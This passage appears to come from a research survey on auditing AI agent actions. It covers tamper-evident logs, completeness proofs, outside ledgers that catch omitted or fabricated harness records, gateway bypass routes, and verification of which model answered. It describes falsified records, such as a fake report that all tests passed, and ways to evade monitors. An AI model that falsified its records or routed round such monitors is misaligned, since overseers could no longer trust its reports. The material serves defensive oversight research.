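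A smaller version of this choice arises with every entry, even when nothing is broken. A computer usually holds newly written data in memory and copies it to disk a little later. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, points out that if the logger lets an action proceed before the copy is finished, a power failure can erase the entry after the action has happened. If the logger waits for the disk, the entry survives, but the wait delays the response. Neither moving the work to a background queue nor using cryptography removes the problem.

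Beshane built a prototype that offers both options and signs a receipt showing whether the entry has reached the disk. With four threads (parallel streams of work), a signed entry held in memory took a median of 142 microseconds. Waiting for the disk took about 4 milliseconds per entry with a single thread, which would add 8 seconds to the 2,000-call task, a small delay for one agent. If a write fails, the prototype stops accepting entries, because continuing would leave a gap in the sequence.

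*Names Are Not Objects* (2026) describes a broker that controls what a coding agent can do, and that writes one record before each permitted operation and another afterwards. If the broker can't write the first record, it too blocks the operation. If it can't write the second, it can only report the failure, because the operation has already happened. The broker's timings leave out the wait for the disk on each record, so they don't include all the time needed to make the records survive a power failure.

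Other designers let the agent continue when recording fails. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's NovaFabric logs its own errors but by default never passes them to the agent. PayPal's gateway rejects requests when its access checks fail but lets traffic through when its usage statistics fail. An early version of the gateway kept usage records in an in-memory queue and lost some without warning when the queue filled up, repeated attempts to send them failed, a server shut down, or a user disconnected early. The engineers moved the records to the proxy's own access log, where a crash should lose only a few seconds of entries.

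The better choice depends on what the action can damage. *Audit-First Rollback Semantics for Safety-Critical Deployment Pipelines* (2026) accepts that cloud services should usually keep running after a failed update, since a half-updated website can still serve its visitors. But a robot with a half-installed grasping skill could move its arm wrongly, so the system should return the robot to the state recorded in its log. The company can't undo a sent email this way, so it could reasonably let its agent keep drafting during a logging failure but hold outgoing emails until their log entries are saved to disk.

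Routing creates a similar dependence on shared equipment. LiteLLM temporarily stops using a model server that returns too many errors, and *Cooldown Landmines* shows that one customer can trigger this pause for everyone. In 90-second tests, an attacker who was active 1.5 to 4% of the time caused the gateway to refuse about two-thirds of another customer's sampled requests. Median delays measured on a healthy gateway do not reflect these refusals.

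### One writer and many agents

Each entry in a hash chain links to the one before it, so the software has to add entries one at a time. If several programs write to the same log without coordination, they can damage it. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, two simultaneous writers silently lost 9.66% of records, and eight lost 31.32%. The Agent Flight Recorder and the recorders by Zhang and Beshane avoid this by sending every entry through a single writer.

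That writer limits the whole system. In Beshane's tests, each write to disk took about 4 milliseconds, so the log accepted roughly 240 entries a second however many threads were waiting. The median wait was about 16 milliseconds with four threads and 32 with eight. Spreading the log over several files didn't help, because one lock still controlled the order of entries. When it didn't wait for the disk, the same prototype handled about 27,000 entries a second. Zhang's recorder handled 390 to 450 entries a second, and storage was again the bottleneck.

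An agent that calls a tool every five seconds produces 0.2 entries a second, so a writer that handles 240 entries a second could serve about 1,200 such agents. If each call needs an entry before and after it, the writer could serve about 600. With more agents than that, entries arrive faster than the writer can store them, and the queue grows until the agents have to wait or the logger drops entries. The company can raise the limit by writing several waiting entries to disk together, as databases often do. It can also give each agent its own log, but then it has no single record of the order in which different agents acted.

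### The delay before anchoring

Frequent checkpoints give the log's owner less time to rewrite new entries, but each checkpoint costs money. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 costs $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They measured the computing work on a test network but assumed the fees and currency price, so the dollar amounts are only illustrative.

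They modelled one event per second, but the agent in the 2,000-call task produces one every five seconds, so its batches take five times as long to fill. The figures below apply their prices to this task.

| Events per batch | Time to fill a batch | Cost on the low-cost network | Cost on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 seconds | $0.46 | $1,377 |
| 100 | 8 minutes 20 seconds | $0.05 | $138 |
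| 1,000 | 83 minutes | less than $0.01 | $14 |

On the low-cost network, saving less than 50 cents is little reason to leave entries exposed for 83 minutes. None of these batch sizes has to slow the agent, because the recorder can send checkpoints in the background. But entries can stay exposed for longer than the table shows. If the blockchain is unavailable, the Agent Flight Recorder lets the agent continue, and new entries stay unprotected until the connection returns. An agent that stops after 30 calls could also leave a batch of 100 open indefinitely, so the recorder should close each batch after a fixed time or a fixed number of events, whichever comes first.

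## Whether everything was recorded, and by whom

Checkpoints cover only the entries the recorder wrote, however often it sends them. Premise 3, that the record is complete, therefore needs separate evidence.

Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, an article about an open-source recorder of that name, gives the example of a vendor that deletes all records of its agent's actions on an embarrassing day. A checkpoint that an outsider already holds can expose the deletion. But if the recorder was switched off that day, there is nothing to delete, and the log still matches every checkpoint. Brian Kuan, who wrote the recorder, points to an intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026, in which an autonomous agent took roughly 17,600 actions over five days and investigators could retrieve only some of its logs.

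Financial auditors have long treated false entries and missing entries as separate problems. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the audit evidence standard for American public companies, distinguishes occurrence (the recorded transactions happened) from completeness (the accounts include every transaction they should). It rates evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company as more reliable than evidence from inside alone, and states that more evidence of the same type can't make up for poor quality. By that standard, ten thousand more signed entries from the same harness would do little to show that nothing is missing.

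A log entry can also be too incomplete to be of much use. Nian and colleagues measure separately whether an action appears in the record and whether enough fields remain to reconstruct it. If the log shows that the agent queried the customer database but omits the query and the answer, an auditor can't tell whose file the agent opened.

Some designs let an auditor detect certain missing entries. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes a recording system for groups of agents, in which separate programs monitor calls to the model, calls to tools, messages between agents, writes to memory, and delegation of tasks. Each program numbers its entries in order, so an auditor who receives entries 14 and 16 can tell that entry 15 is missing. An action that takes an unmonitored route never gets a number, and *HANSARD* lists such routes among its remaining assumptions. In the Agent Flight Recorder, an event that never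 reaches the recorder leaves no gap in the chain, and Bindschaedler and colleagues call completeness an "explicit non-goal" of the system.

### Two histories with the same log

Zhao proves that no improvement to the log itself can solve this problem. The proof assumes that the agent and the team that runs it write and sign their own log, and that they may leave out actions but never invent them. It also assumes that independent writers, such as a mail gateway that another team runs, accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the agent's team can't alter those records.

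An auditor applies a fixed rule to the records to judge a claim supported, contradicted or undecidable. The rule is sound if it never labels a false claim "supported" or a true one "contradicted".

For example, proving that every external email the agent sent this month had a grant (the recorded permission described earlier) takes five steps.

1. In one possible history, the agent sends emails A and B. Both have grants, and the agent logs both.
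2. In another, the agent also sends email C, which has no grant, and leaves it out of the log.
3. The log is identical in the two histories, including its hashes and signatures. Any checkpoints are identical too, because they summarise only the entries that the agent's team submitted.
4. A rule that reads only this log must return the same verdict for both histories.
5. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first. A sound rule can therefore return only "undecidable".

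The same argument works for any log that shows no violation, because there is always a second possible history with one more email. A stronger hash function or a better-protected key would not help, since neither changes step 3. The argument also assumes that the team never invents entries. If the team could invent them, the log would prove even less.

The proof shows that omissions are possible, not that they are likely. A company with careful engineers and nothing to hide may well have a complete log, and an auditor who knows the engineers may reasonably believe that it does. But the auditor would be relying on the engineers, and the signatures would add no evidence that the log is complete.

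Refuting the claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. If the mail gateway recorded an email from the agent, and the grant server's complete log for the period contains no grant for it, the claim is false even if other records are missing. One such email settles Zhao's March case. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence about every email, including any that appear in no record the company has handed over. A log that contains a violation is therefore much stronger evidence against the claim than a clean log from the same writer is for it.

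Even proving a violation can require a complete log. The violation here is a missing grant, so the auditor has to know that the grant server's log has no gaps. If the server lost an hour of entries, the grant may have existed, and the correct verdict for an email sent in that hour is "undecidable".

To support the claim, an auditor needs records that would have revealed any violation. A mail gateway can provide them if every external email has to pass through it and someone compares its log with the agent's. Zhao says this independent coverage is necessary but not sufficient, because the auditor must also establish that no email could bypass the gateway.

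### What agent frameworks keep

In *HEARSAY*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited sixteen open-source agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, to see whether each one keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. The title refers to the courtroom rule that a party's statements about its own conduct don't prove what it did.

Three of the sixteen frameworks keep an append-only log, in which the software adds entries without changing old ones, but each framework writes its own log. One of the three also stores a checksum, a kind of hash, which it computes itself. The other thirteen keep no such log.

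A language model carried out the audit. It read each framework's source code three times and had to quote the file and line behind each verdict. A model from a second company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and also found no framework that passed. It gave the remaining framework partial credit, but a human recheck supported the first model's verdict. Two people rechecked 33 of the audit's verdicts on other properties and agreed with 26, just short of the 80% standard Dai and colleagues had set. The audit leaves out products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

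The result is still believable, partly because a framework can hardly pass this test by itself. Something outside the framework has to write an independent record. A company could add such a recorder to any of the sixteen frameworks, but the audit covers them as installed, with nothing added.

Dai and colleagues then tested what a hash chain adds. They added one to the record kept by aider, a coding assistant, and modified aider to falsify that record. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's first reply. In another 14, it added a paragraph the model never wrote, saying the model had rerun the whole test suite and every test had passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 records. A hash chain protects a false entry as well as a true one, so this result was predictable, and the test is best read as a demonstration.

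More surprisingly, an unmodified version of SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, left some model replies out of its records. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per reply. In one run the model sent three, and SWE-agent rejected the reply and asked for a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. The same happened when a call contained an argument that SWE-agent doesn't accept.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made 412 tool calls in 28 runs, and 37 of the calls (9%) were missing from the saved records. At least one call was missing in 19 runs. SWE-agent dropped 21 of the calls because they came in replies with several calls, and 14 because they included an argument it rejected. The other two remain unexplained.

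SWE-agent didn't run the calls it refused, so leaving them out of the record hid no file changes, but it did hide what the model had tried to do. If an email agent asked for three customers' files at once, and then for only one after its harness refused, a record like SWE-agent's would contain only the second request. An investigator reading that record wouldn't know to ask why the agent had requested the other two customers' files.

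Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered records with an outside account of the same runs and found 33 that would mislead a reader, though nothing in those records set them apart from the rest. Nearly all 33 came from SWE-agent.

### A ledger outside the harness

That outside account came from a second writer, a process outside the harness's control that keeps its own record of the same events. Any harness has to call a model and act on files or programs, so Dai and colleagues recorded both. A logging proxy forwarded each model request and reply and kept a copy, while another program recorded every process that started and every file that changed. The harness couldn't write to the resulting ledger, which had its own hash chain and public timestamps.

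Software then divided the harness's record and the ledger into units, such as one model reply or the arguments of one tool call, and compared them in both directions. A unit found only in the ledger is an omission from the record, while a unit found only in the record is either a fabrication or a genuine unit that someone has rewritten. Dai and colleagues call the second comparison, from the record to the ledger, the reverse check. Financial auditors similarly trace outside documents into a company's books and the books back to outside documents. The table shows how the method would treat three hypothetical events in the email task.

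| Event | Harness's record | Outside ledger | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model asks for customer file 4471 | Present | Present | None |
| The model asks for customer file 5820 | Missing | Present | Omission |
| The model states that it checked the recipient's address | Present | Missing | Fabrication |

The software only matches text, so this is still a non-judging control. The ledger can show that the model produced certain words, but not that they were true. If the model stated that it had checked the address when it had not, both accounts would contain that statement and the software would report no mismatch.

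Each record format needs its own rule for dividing the record into units, and each rule took 15 to 26 lines of code. Most formats also need a short list of exemptions for text that the harness legitimately writes but never exchanges with the model. Without the exemptions, the reverse check would report that text as fabricated.

### How well the comparison worked

To test the method, Dai and colleagues copied genuine records and made one change in each copy. They removed a unit, rewrote one, or added one for something that never happened. They used the unaltered originals to measure false alarms.

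| Records tested | Alterations reported | Unaltered records flagged by the reverse check |
|---|---|---|
| Runs used to develop the rules | 98 of 115 | Not measured |
| Held-out runs, with some exemptions added after reading them | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the original exemptions, 1 with all of them |
| Runs made after the rules were fixed, three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Later runs under the same rules, two more harnesses | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

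The third row is the best evidence, because Dai and colleagues fixed the rules and exemptions before the runs began, and the software read each record on its own, as an auditor would. The reverse check flagged all 199 unaltered records that they compared with the ledger of a different run, so the row's perfect score on unaltered records isn't the result of a check too lax to notice anything.

The figures in the second row are less clean. With only the exemptions that Dai and colleagues had named beforehand, the reverse check flagged almost a third of the unaltered records. Most of these false alarms occurred because a run's final tool output goes into the harness's record but never back to the model, so the model side of the ledger doesn't contain it. Dai and colleagues had exempted such outputs for one record format, and after reading the results they extended the exemption to two more.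 A company that applied the method to an unfamiliar harness would probably get similar false alarms until its engineers worked out the exemptions.

The 52 in the fourth row includes five omissions that Dai and colleagues found only after decoding one harness's exported database. The scoring script they had committed to couldn't read that database properly and found only three of the harness's eight omissions.

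Some of the 84 records were incomplete, even though the reverse check's count was zero. The comparison in the other direction reported missing tool calls in 15 records, and all were real omissions by SWE-agent. Under its preset thresholds, it missed four more SWE-agent records that lacked calls, so the method finds most gaps of this kind but not all.

Exempting the final output also has a drawback. Among the 66 altered records in the third row, the only rewrite the software missed changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in the last tool output of a run. This matters because an investigator is likely to care how a task ended. The environment side offers some protection through the exit code, a number that a program returns when it stops to indicate success or failure. An investigator can use it to tell that a test failed, but not to recover the original text of the output.

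Exit codes mattered even more when the harness also gave the model false results. For 14 runs, Dai and colleagues added software that changed a failed test result into a pass before either the model or the record received it. The proxy copied what the harness sent to the model, so the false result entered the ledger too. A company that logged only its model traffic would therefore have had two matching records that were both wrong. A test failed in 11 of these runs, and the exit codes revealed the false result in all 11, with no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs.

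Another model tried to write fabrications that would get past the rules. It succeeded only by repeating genuine text, and a one-line change to the software blocked that method.

All this adds little to the running overhead discussed under Premise 1. The proxy added a median of about 1.2 milliseconds per model call. The ledger needs to hold about 1.08 times as much data as the records it checks. The prototype used 2.78 times as much because two harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the ledger kept each version. The engineering is probably the larger burden, since someone has to install the second writer, keep it separate from the harness, and update the rules when a record format changes.

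The experiments covered five coding harnesses and fourteen tasks, each lasting at most seven minutes. An agent that runs for days would produce much longer records, with more retries and interruptions. An email agent also acts largely on other computers. A log of local processes might show that a program connected to the mail server, but not what the message contained or who received it. The mail gateway would have to keep the second log, on the environment side.

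### If the operator rewrites the ledger

Dai and colleagues assume that the operator, the party running the system and its ledger, is honest. A dishonest operator could change both of the accounts that the software compares so that they match. An auditor needs a copy that the operator can't change to detect this.

The model provider may have an independent record of the calls. Dai and colleagues retrieved OpenAI's stored copies of all 708 model calls behind the third row of the table, and each matched the ledger byte for byte. The two harnesses tested later stream their replies, and the provider returned copies of only 192 of 268 calls for one and 234 of 316 for the other. All the returned copies matched, but roughly a quarter of these two harnesses' calls had no provider copy to compare with the ledger.

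Providers also delete their copies. OpenAI states that its Responses interface stores data for at least 30 days by default, and that it normally keeps its abuse-detection logs for up to 30 days. If a customer complains six weeks after receiving an email, the provider's copy may already be gone. Approved customers can choose "Zero Data Retention", which turns off this storage of responses and, with some exceptions, keeps customer content out of the abuse logs. A company that handles confidential files has good reason to choose this option, but it then loses a copy that it couldn't have altered. The provider's copy also doesn't show what happened outside the model call, such as what the mail server actually sent.

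*Notarized Agents* has the services that an agent contacts issue receipts for its actions, which provides a record from outside the agent. The paper measured about 0.45 milliseconds of processing for a service to create each receipt, and the service can publish the receipt after replying. But a lack of receipts could mean either that the agent did nothing or that it used only services that don't issue them. According to the paper, no services had adopted the scheme in 2026.

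Receipts also have a second completeness problem, as does any log that someone else searches for the auditor, because the results can leave out entries. If a public log holds twenty receipts for an agent and the log's operator returns only ten, each of the ten has a valid inclusion proof, but none of the proofs shows that ten others exist. *Notarized Agents* suggests three ways to close this gap: the log's operator can sign a statement that its answer is complete, the auditor can download the whole log, or services can send every receipt to several independent logs.

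### Gateways as second writers

A company that already routes its model calls through a gateway can use the gateway's log as a second record. A separate program writes this log, and the harness can't edit it if the company has set the permissions properly. Comparing the two logs can then reveal calls that the harness left out.

Researchers who test agents avoid relying on a single record of what an agent did. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), which measures how often coding agents go beyond their instructions, combines a wrapper that records shell commands with the agent's own stream of events, because the verdict can't account for actions that the observer missed. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) collects its evidence from channels that the agents can't manipulate and takes snapshots of the environment before and after each run. A snapshot can reveal a changed file even if nobody logged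 the change. But these researchers build the whole environment and decide what the agent can reach. In a company, there may be routes that the gateway's owner doesn't know about.

#### Direct connections

The simplest way to bypass a gateway is to call the model provider directly. A programmer might put a provider's access key into a script for a quick test and leave it there. The gateway then doesn't record the script's calls, and its usage charts don't show that any are missing.

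Lyzr's *How to detect LLM calls that bypass your AI gateway* (2026), a vendor's guide, recommends comparing the keys registered with the provider against those the gateway holds, and the provider's bill against the gateway's token count. For example, if the gateway counted 410 million tokens in a month and the provider billed for 430 million, about 20 million may have bypassed the gateway. This check doesn't require anyone to read prompts. But the bill covers only accounts that the company knows about, so it omits calls made through an employee's personal account or to a different provider.

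Lyzr considers controlling credentials a more durable fix than filtering network traffic. If only the gateway holds the provider keys, a direct call with the company's account fails. The agent could still use someone else's key, so it makes sense to restrict the network as well for an agent that handles sensitive data. Dai and colleagues restricted the network in the runs behind their strongest result. The logging proxy was the harness's only network route out, and no outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. This restriction is easier to impose on an agent in its own isolated environment than on one that runs on an employee's laptop.

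Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that hardware attestation, a signed statement about which software is running, could also show an outsider that the company's gateway is running an unmodified program. An auditor would still need evidence that the agent's traffic has to go through the gateway.

#### Local models and tools

Some traffic never leaves the machine or the company's internal network. Lyzr's examples are an agent calling another agent and an agent using a tool server that runs as a local process. Neither route has a checkpoint to bypass.

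A model that runs on the agent's own computer is even harder to account for. It needs no provider key and produces no bill, and no outside company has a copy of its replies. If the agent can start a local model, a gateway isn't enough to support its operator's claim to log every model call. The operator would need something closer to the environment side of Dai and colleagues' ledger, which records the processes that start on the machine.

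For other claims, the local model doesn't matter. If a company claims that every external email had a grant, the mail gateway is the right second writer whichever model wrote the email, because the email has to pass through it. But the gateway won't record a customer file that the agent uploads to a file-sharing site, so it can't support the broader claim that no customer data left the company without approval. The second writer has to be on the route the claim covers, so a company making several claims may need several writers.

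Routing can therefore make Premise 3 true within a boundary, such as all email that leaves through the company's mail system, but it can't show that the agent did nothing outside that boundary. According to Zhao, even the recommended evidence can't establish that no action bypassed every recorded path.

#### Shared accounts

Even a gateway that nothing can bypass may not show who acted. In one of Zhao's constructed examples, the agent's signed log lists three external emails with attachments, while the mail gateway recorded four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth email without logging it, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. The discrepancy is real, but the auditor can't blame the agent for it without another record, such as one identifying the program that sent the message.

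Shared access keys cause the same problem at a model gateway. If twenty agents use one key, the gateway's log can show that a call took place but not which agent made it. Giving each agent its own account and key takes little effort and solves most of the problem, provided that employees don't use the agents' accounts or keys themselves.

The two logs also need a common identifier for each action, so that software can match the agent's entry with the gateway's. Matching by time and recipient may be enough for an agent that sends three emails a day, but if an agent sends hundreds an hour, some to the same customer, the auditor would have to guess which entries belong together.

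## Whether the stated model produced the output

The gateway can record only which model the company asked for, even if every call passes through it. The provider decides which model answers, so Premise 4, that the record identifies the system that acted, needs evidence about what happened on the provider's machines.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could save money without telling its customers. It could send requests to a smaller model at busy times, skip some of the model's layers, drop early parts of a conversation, or reuse an answer to a similar request. It could also quantize the model, storing each of its weights (the learned numbers that determine its output) in fewer bits. A 4-bit copy of a 16-bit model needs about a quarter of the memory and can still write a fluent email, so an employee reading it may not notice the change.

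### Why hashing the model file isn't enough

A company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers can hash the file and compare the result with a published hash. A match shows that the right file is on the disk, but the server may still have loaded a different file, quantized the weights while loading them, or used the wrong settings to choose tokens. Writing the file's hash into every log entry doesn't help, because the harness can put the same hash next to any text. OPAQUE, a company that sells protected computing, said in a statement reported by Infosecurity Magazine that having the weights and controlling the servers doesn't prove that an approved model ran unmodified.

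Running the stated model again on the same input and comparing the outputs is an unreliable check, because the outputs often differ even when the same model produced both. A computer rounds the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, if it keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010.

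A model's answer depends on billions of such sums, and the server orders them partly according to how many requests it is handling at that moment. Changing the order changes the results only slightly, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one the model writes, and the rest of the answer builds on that token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which Qwen-3-235B was given the same input 1,000 times and produced 80 different texts, even though its most likely token was always chosen. A difference between the hashes of two answers therefore doesn't prove that the provider did anything wrong.

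Engineers can remove this variation by fixing the hardware, the software and the order of the additions, so that a verifier can require an exact match. But providers use many kinds of chips and software, so Karvonen and colleagues expect that verifiers will still need methods that tolerate small differences. Making different machines agree can also be slow. Song cites a library for reproducible calculation that slows a single graphics processor by 58 to 98%.

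### Hardware attestation

Attestation avoids the rerun by having the hardware report which software it is running. In outline, it takes three steps.

1. As the server starts, its processor hashes the software it loads. This hash is called a measurement.
2. The processor signs the measurement with a key that depends on a secret the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key and compares the measurement with the expected one.

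This identifies the program, but doesn't show that it used the stated weights or produced the answer. One way to show this is for the measured program to check the weights' hash before loading them and sign each answer with a key that never leaves the protected part of the machine. Another is to encrypt the weights and give the decryption key only to a machine with the right measurement. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes a 2025 design of this second type by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, who presented it as an early sketch.

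A recent specification would give such evidence a common format. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in August that OPAQUE had contributed TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence), developed with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. According to Infosecurity Magazine, a TRACE record links an agent's runtime environment, software, policies, data classifications and tools in one piece of hardware-backed evidence. It builds on existing internet standards for attestation and can be anchored in a public ledger.

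TRACE is still new. Its PyPI page, *TRACE v0.1*, labels the software package a developer preview that may change in incompatible ways before version 1.0. The package had nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but automated systems can account for many of those, so the total is a poor measure of how many companies use it.

A TRACE record also covers only the machine that produced it. If the email agent's harness runs on an attested server but calls a hosted model over the internet, the record can show which harness ran and under which policy, but not which model produced the output. The provider would have to attest its own servers for the company to verify that.

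#### Cost and trust

Song cites measurements on Nvidia's H100 graphics processor in which protected computing reduced throughput by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4% with one. If every call took longer in proportion, the larger loss would add about 30 minutes to the 2,000-call task described earlier, and the smaller one about five. The Aegis gateway added 17 seconds. Attestation therefore slows a busy provider only slightly, but it can add far more time than logging does.

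The verifier has to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, and the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from timing or power use. noze reports that Nvidia's description of the H100's protection excludes sophisticated physical attacks. This matters because the party under suspicion may own the building where the chip is installed.

A measurement taken at launch also may not reveal a change that an intruder makes later. MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* describes attestation at launch as well established, but continuous attestation while a program runs as "largely undefined".

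A large advantage of attestation is that customers can use it even when the provider keeps the model's weights secret. However, the provider has to offer it, and someone the customer trusts has to say which measurement belongs to the advertised model.

### Replaying an answer with the same random seed

Someone who has the model's weights can check an answer without special hardware. Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, repeats the calculation and tests whether any differences are small enough to be rounding error.

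A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. In a common sampling method, the server adds random noise to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. A setting called the temperature controls how much the noise affects the choice. A number called a seed determines the random sequence, so a verifier with the same seed can recreate the noise exactly.

The verifier feeds the prompt and the provider's answer into its own copy of the model. At each position it works out which token it would have chosen after the provider's text so far, which keeps one early difference from spoiling the rest of the comparison. The Token-DiFR score for that position is

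`score = (logit[v] + T × noise[v]) − (logit[p] + T × noise[p])`

Here v is the verifier's token, p is the provider's token and T is the temperature. Suppose the email begins "Your account", T is 1, and only three next tokens are possible. The numbers are invented.

| Token | Logit | Noise | Total | Score if the provider chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| balance | 5.00 | 0.48 | 5.48 | 0.02 |
| total | 4.60 | 0.90 | 5.50 | 0 |
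| number | 2.00 | 0.30 | 2.30 | 3.20 |

The verifier would choose "total". If the provider's email has "balance" instead, the gap is only 0.02, which rounding could explain. If it has "number", rounding is a very unlikely explanation, and the provider probably used a different model, seed or setting. One token is weak evidence, so the verifier caps extreme scores, averages over many tokens, and compares the average with a threshold taken from runs known to be honest.

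#### How well replay works

Karvonen and colleagues tested three open-weight models with about a million output tokens for each configuration. With a shared seed, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. They measured detection by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of honest and dishonest runs, and considered only detectors with at most 1% false alarms. For 4-bit quantization, the AUC passed 0.999 within 300 output tokens, about the length of a business email.

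Smaller changes took more text to detect, typically 1,000 to 5,000 tokens when only the model's stored working memory of the conversation was quantized. A company could therefore detect crude quantization from one email but might need a batch of emails to detect a subtler change, and the result would then apply to the batch as a whole.

Detection was hardest when the verifier had to accept several kinds of hardware as honest. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the standard score then failed to detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or a simulated bug that picked at random between the two most likely tokens 1% of the time. Scores that gave more weight to rare large gaps restored good detection.

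One widely used software library produced such large differences for the same model that Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main set of honest runs. Setting a threshold is therefore partly a decision about how much variation a customer should accept. A provider that runs unusual but legitimate software could fail the check, and a very loose threshold could pass a provider that has lowered quality to save money.

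#### Who pays, and who can use it

The provider does no extra computing, because the tokens it already returns are the evidence. The verifier has to rerun the model, but a model can process finished text three to five times faster than it can write new text.

For an agent, most of that cost comes from processing the input. In the 2,000-call task, a model that writes 50 tokens a second for five seconds produces 250 tokens per call, or 500,000 in all. If it reads 100 tokens for each one it writes, as in Liu's example, a full check processes about 50 million tokens. At an illustrative $3 per million tokens, that would cost about $150. Checking a random 1% of the calls would cost about $1.50 and would still tend to expose a provider that uses a quantized model for every call.

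The verifier needs the weights, the full prompt, the sampling method and the seed. A company that wants this check must therefore log the text and the settings, not only hashes. The method suits customers of open-weight models and providers that check their own servers. Karvonen and colleagues haven't tested it on speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to accept or reject.

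If a provider won't share seeds, customers can set the temperature to zero, which removes the randomness from sampling. This works today for open-weight models and would catch honest mistakes. But a dishonest provider could run the correct model for zero-temperature requests and a cheaper one for everything else.

### Fingerprints of the model's internal values

Tokens are weak evidence of which model produced them, because a quantized model and the original usually choose the same ones. Their activations, the numbers a model computes while producing each token, differ even when the tokens match. A provider can send a small fingerprint of the activations with its answer, and a verifier who has the weights can recompute the activations and check them against the fingerprint.

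TOPLOC, an early method of this kind, records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the model's last hidden layer. Song gives its size as 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues' alternative, Activation-DiFR, shortens the whole list of activations with a random matrix that both parties generate from a shared seed:

`f = P × a`

The list a may contain 4,096 numbers or more, while the fingerprint f may contain only eight. Random matrices of this type roughly preserve distances, so if two lists of activations are far apart, their fingerprints usually are too. The verifier computes its own fingerprint and measures how far it is from f.

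Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 from two output tokens. Detecting the subtler change to the model's working memory required far more data when the provider and verifier used different types of processor. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, reaching an AUC of 0.999 on the same type of processor required 0.28 bytes per token with Activation-DiFR and 0.56 with TOPLOC. On different types, Activation-DiFR required 7.25 bytes per token and TOPLOC required 32. Even at 7.25 bytes per token, the fingerprints for the 2,000-call task would fill less than four megabytes, but the provider has to modify its serving software to collect them.

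Fingerprints show that the correct model processed a text, but not that it generated the text. A provider, one of its employees, or an intruder on its servers could write anything, such as a forged email, run it through the model, and send valid fingerprints. Replay with a seed would detect this.

Karvonen and colleagues argue that a provider gains little by cheating this way, because it has to run the correct model anyway. Their own speed figures weaken this argument, because a model processes finished text several times faster than it writes. A provider could therefore draft answers with a small model and run the large one once over each draft, which Song calls "laundering". When the stakes are high, Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both of their methods, the seed to constrain the choice of words and the fingerprint to constrain the calculation behind it.

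### Zero-knowledge proofs of the whole calculation

Replay and fingerprints require the verifier to have the model's weights, which the provider of a closed model won't hand over. A zero-knowledge proof can convince someone that a calculation was correct without revealing its secret inputs. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, similar to a hash, then attaches a proof to each answer. Customers check the proof against the commitment on an ordinary computer.

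Until recently, proving which model produced an output took too long to be practical. The 2024 system zkLLM needed 803 seconds to prove one forward pass (one run of the calculation) through a model with 13 billion parameters. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days if every token needed a new proof. Newer systems prove a whole stretch of text at once.

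In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, which it built with academic and industry partners and tested on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a speed of about 110 tokens per second on one H100, or about nine seconds for 1,000 tokens. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens on the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

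Each FlashProve proof is about 19 megabytes and takes a customer about 17 seconds to check. Generating the proof still takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally.

#### Which calculation the proof covers

FlashProve proves an integer version of the model, because exact proofs don't work well with rounded arithmetic. That version doesn't always choose the same tokens as the ordinary one. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the developers compared 192 replies from ordinary serving software with the integer model's top choices. None of the replies matched at every position, although all came from an honest run.

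The main benchmark also checked only one generated token per request. FlashProve can check every token of a stored reply at about the same speed, but under a looser rule that accepts tokens other than the model's top choice. The system handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, which an agent that keeps rereading its own history would soon exceed. Customers have to get the model's commitment from someone they trust, since a dishonest provider could publish a commitment to a cheaper model and give valid proofs for that model's answers.

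The proofs in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) cover more of how an answer is generated, including random sampling and the point at which the model stops. On one graphics processor, Sable proved 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds, for about 6.4 cents. Across the models Solberg tested, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the same integer model.

The proof is exact only if the provider serves that integer model to its customers, and the integer model is slightly worse. Its top token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. Sable's proofs also reveal some information about the calculation, and Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. Sable therefore suits open-weight models. An auditor could use it to check an answer without downloading the weights or owning a graphics processor.

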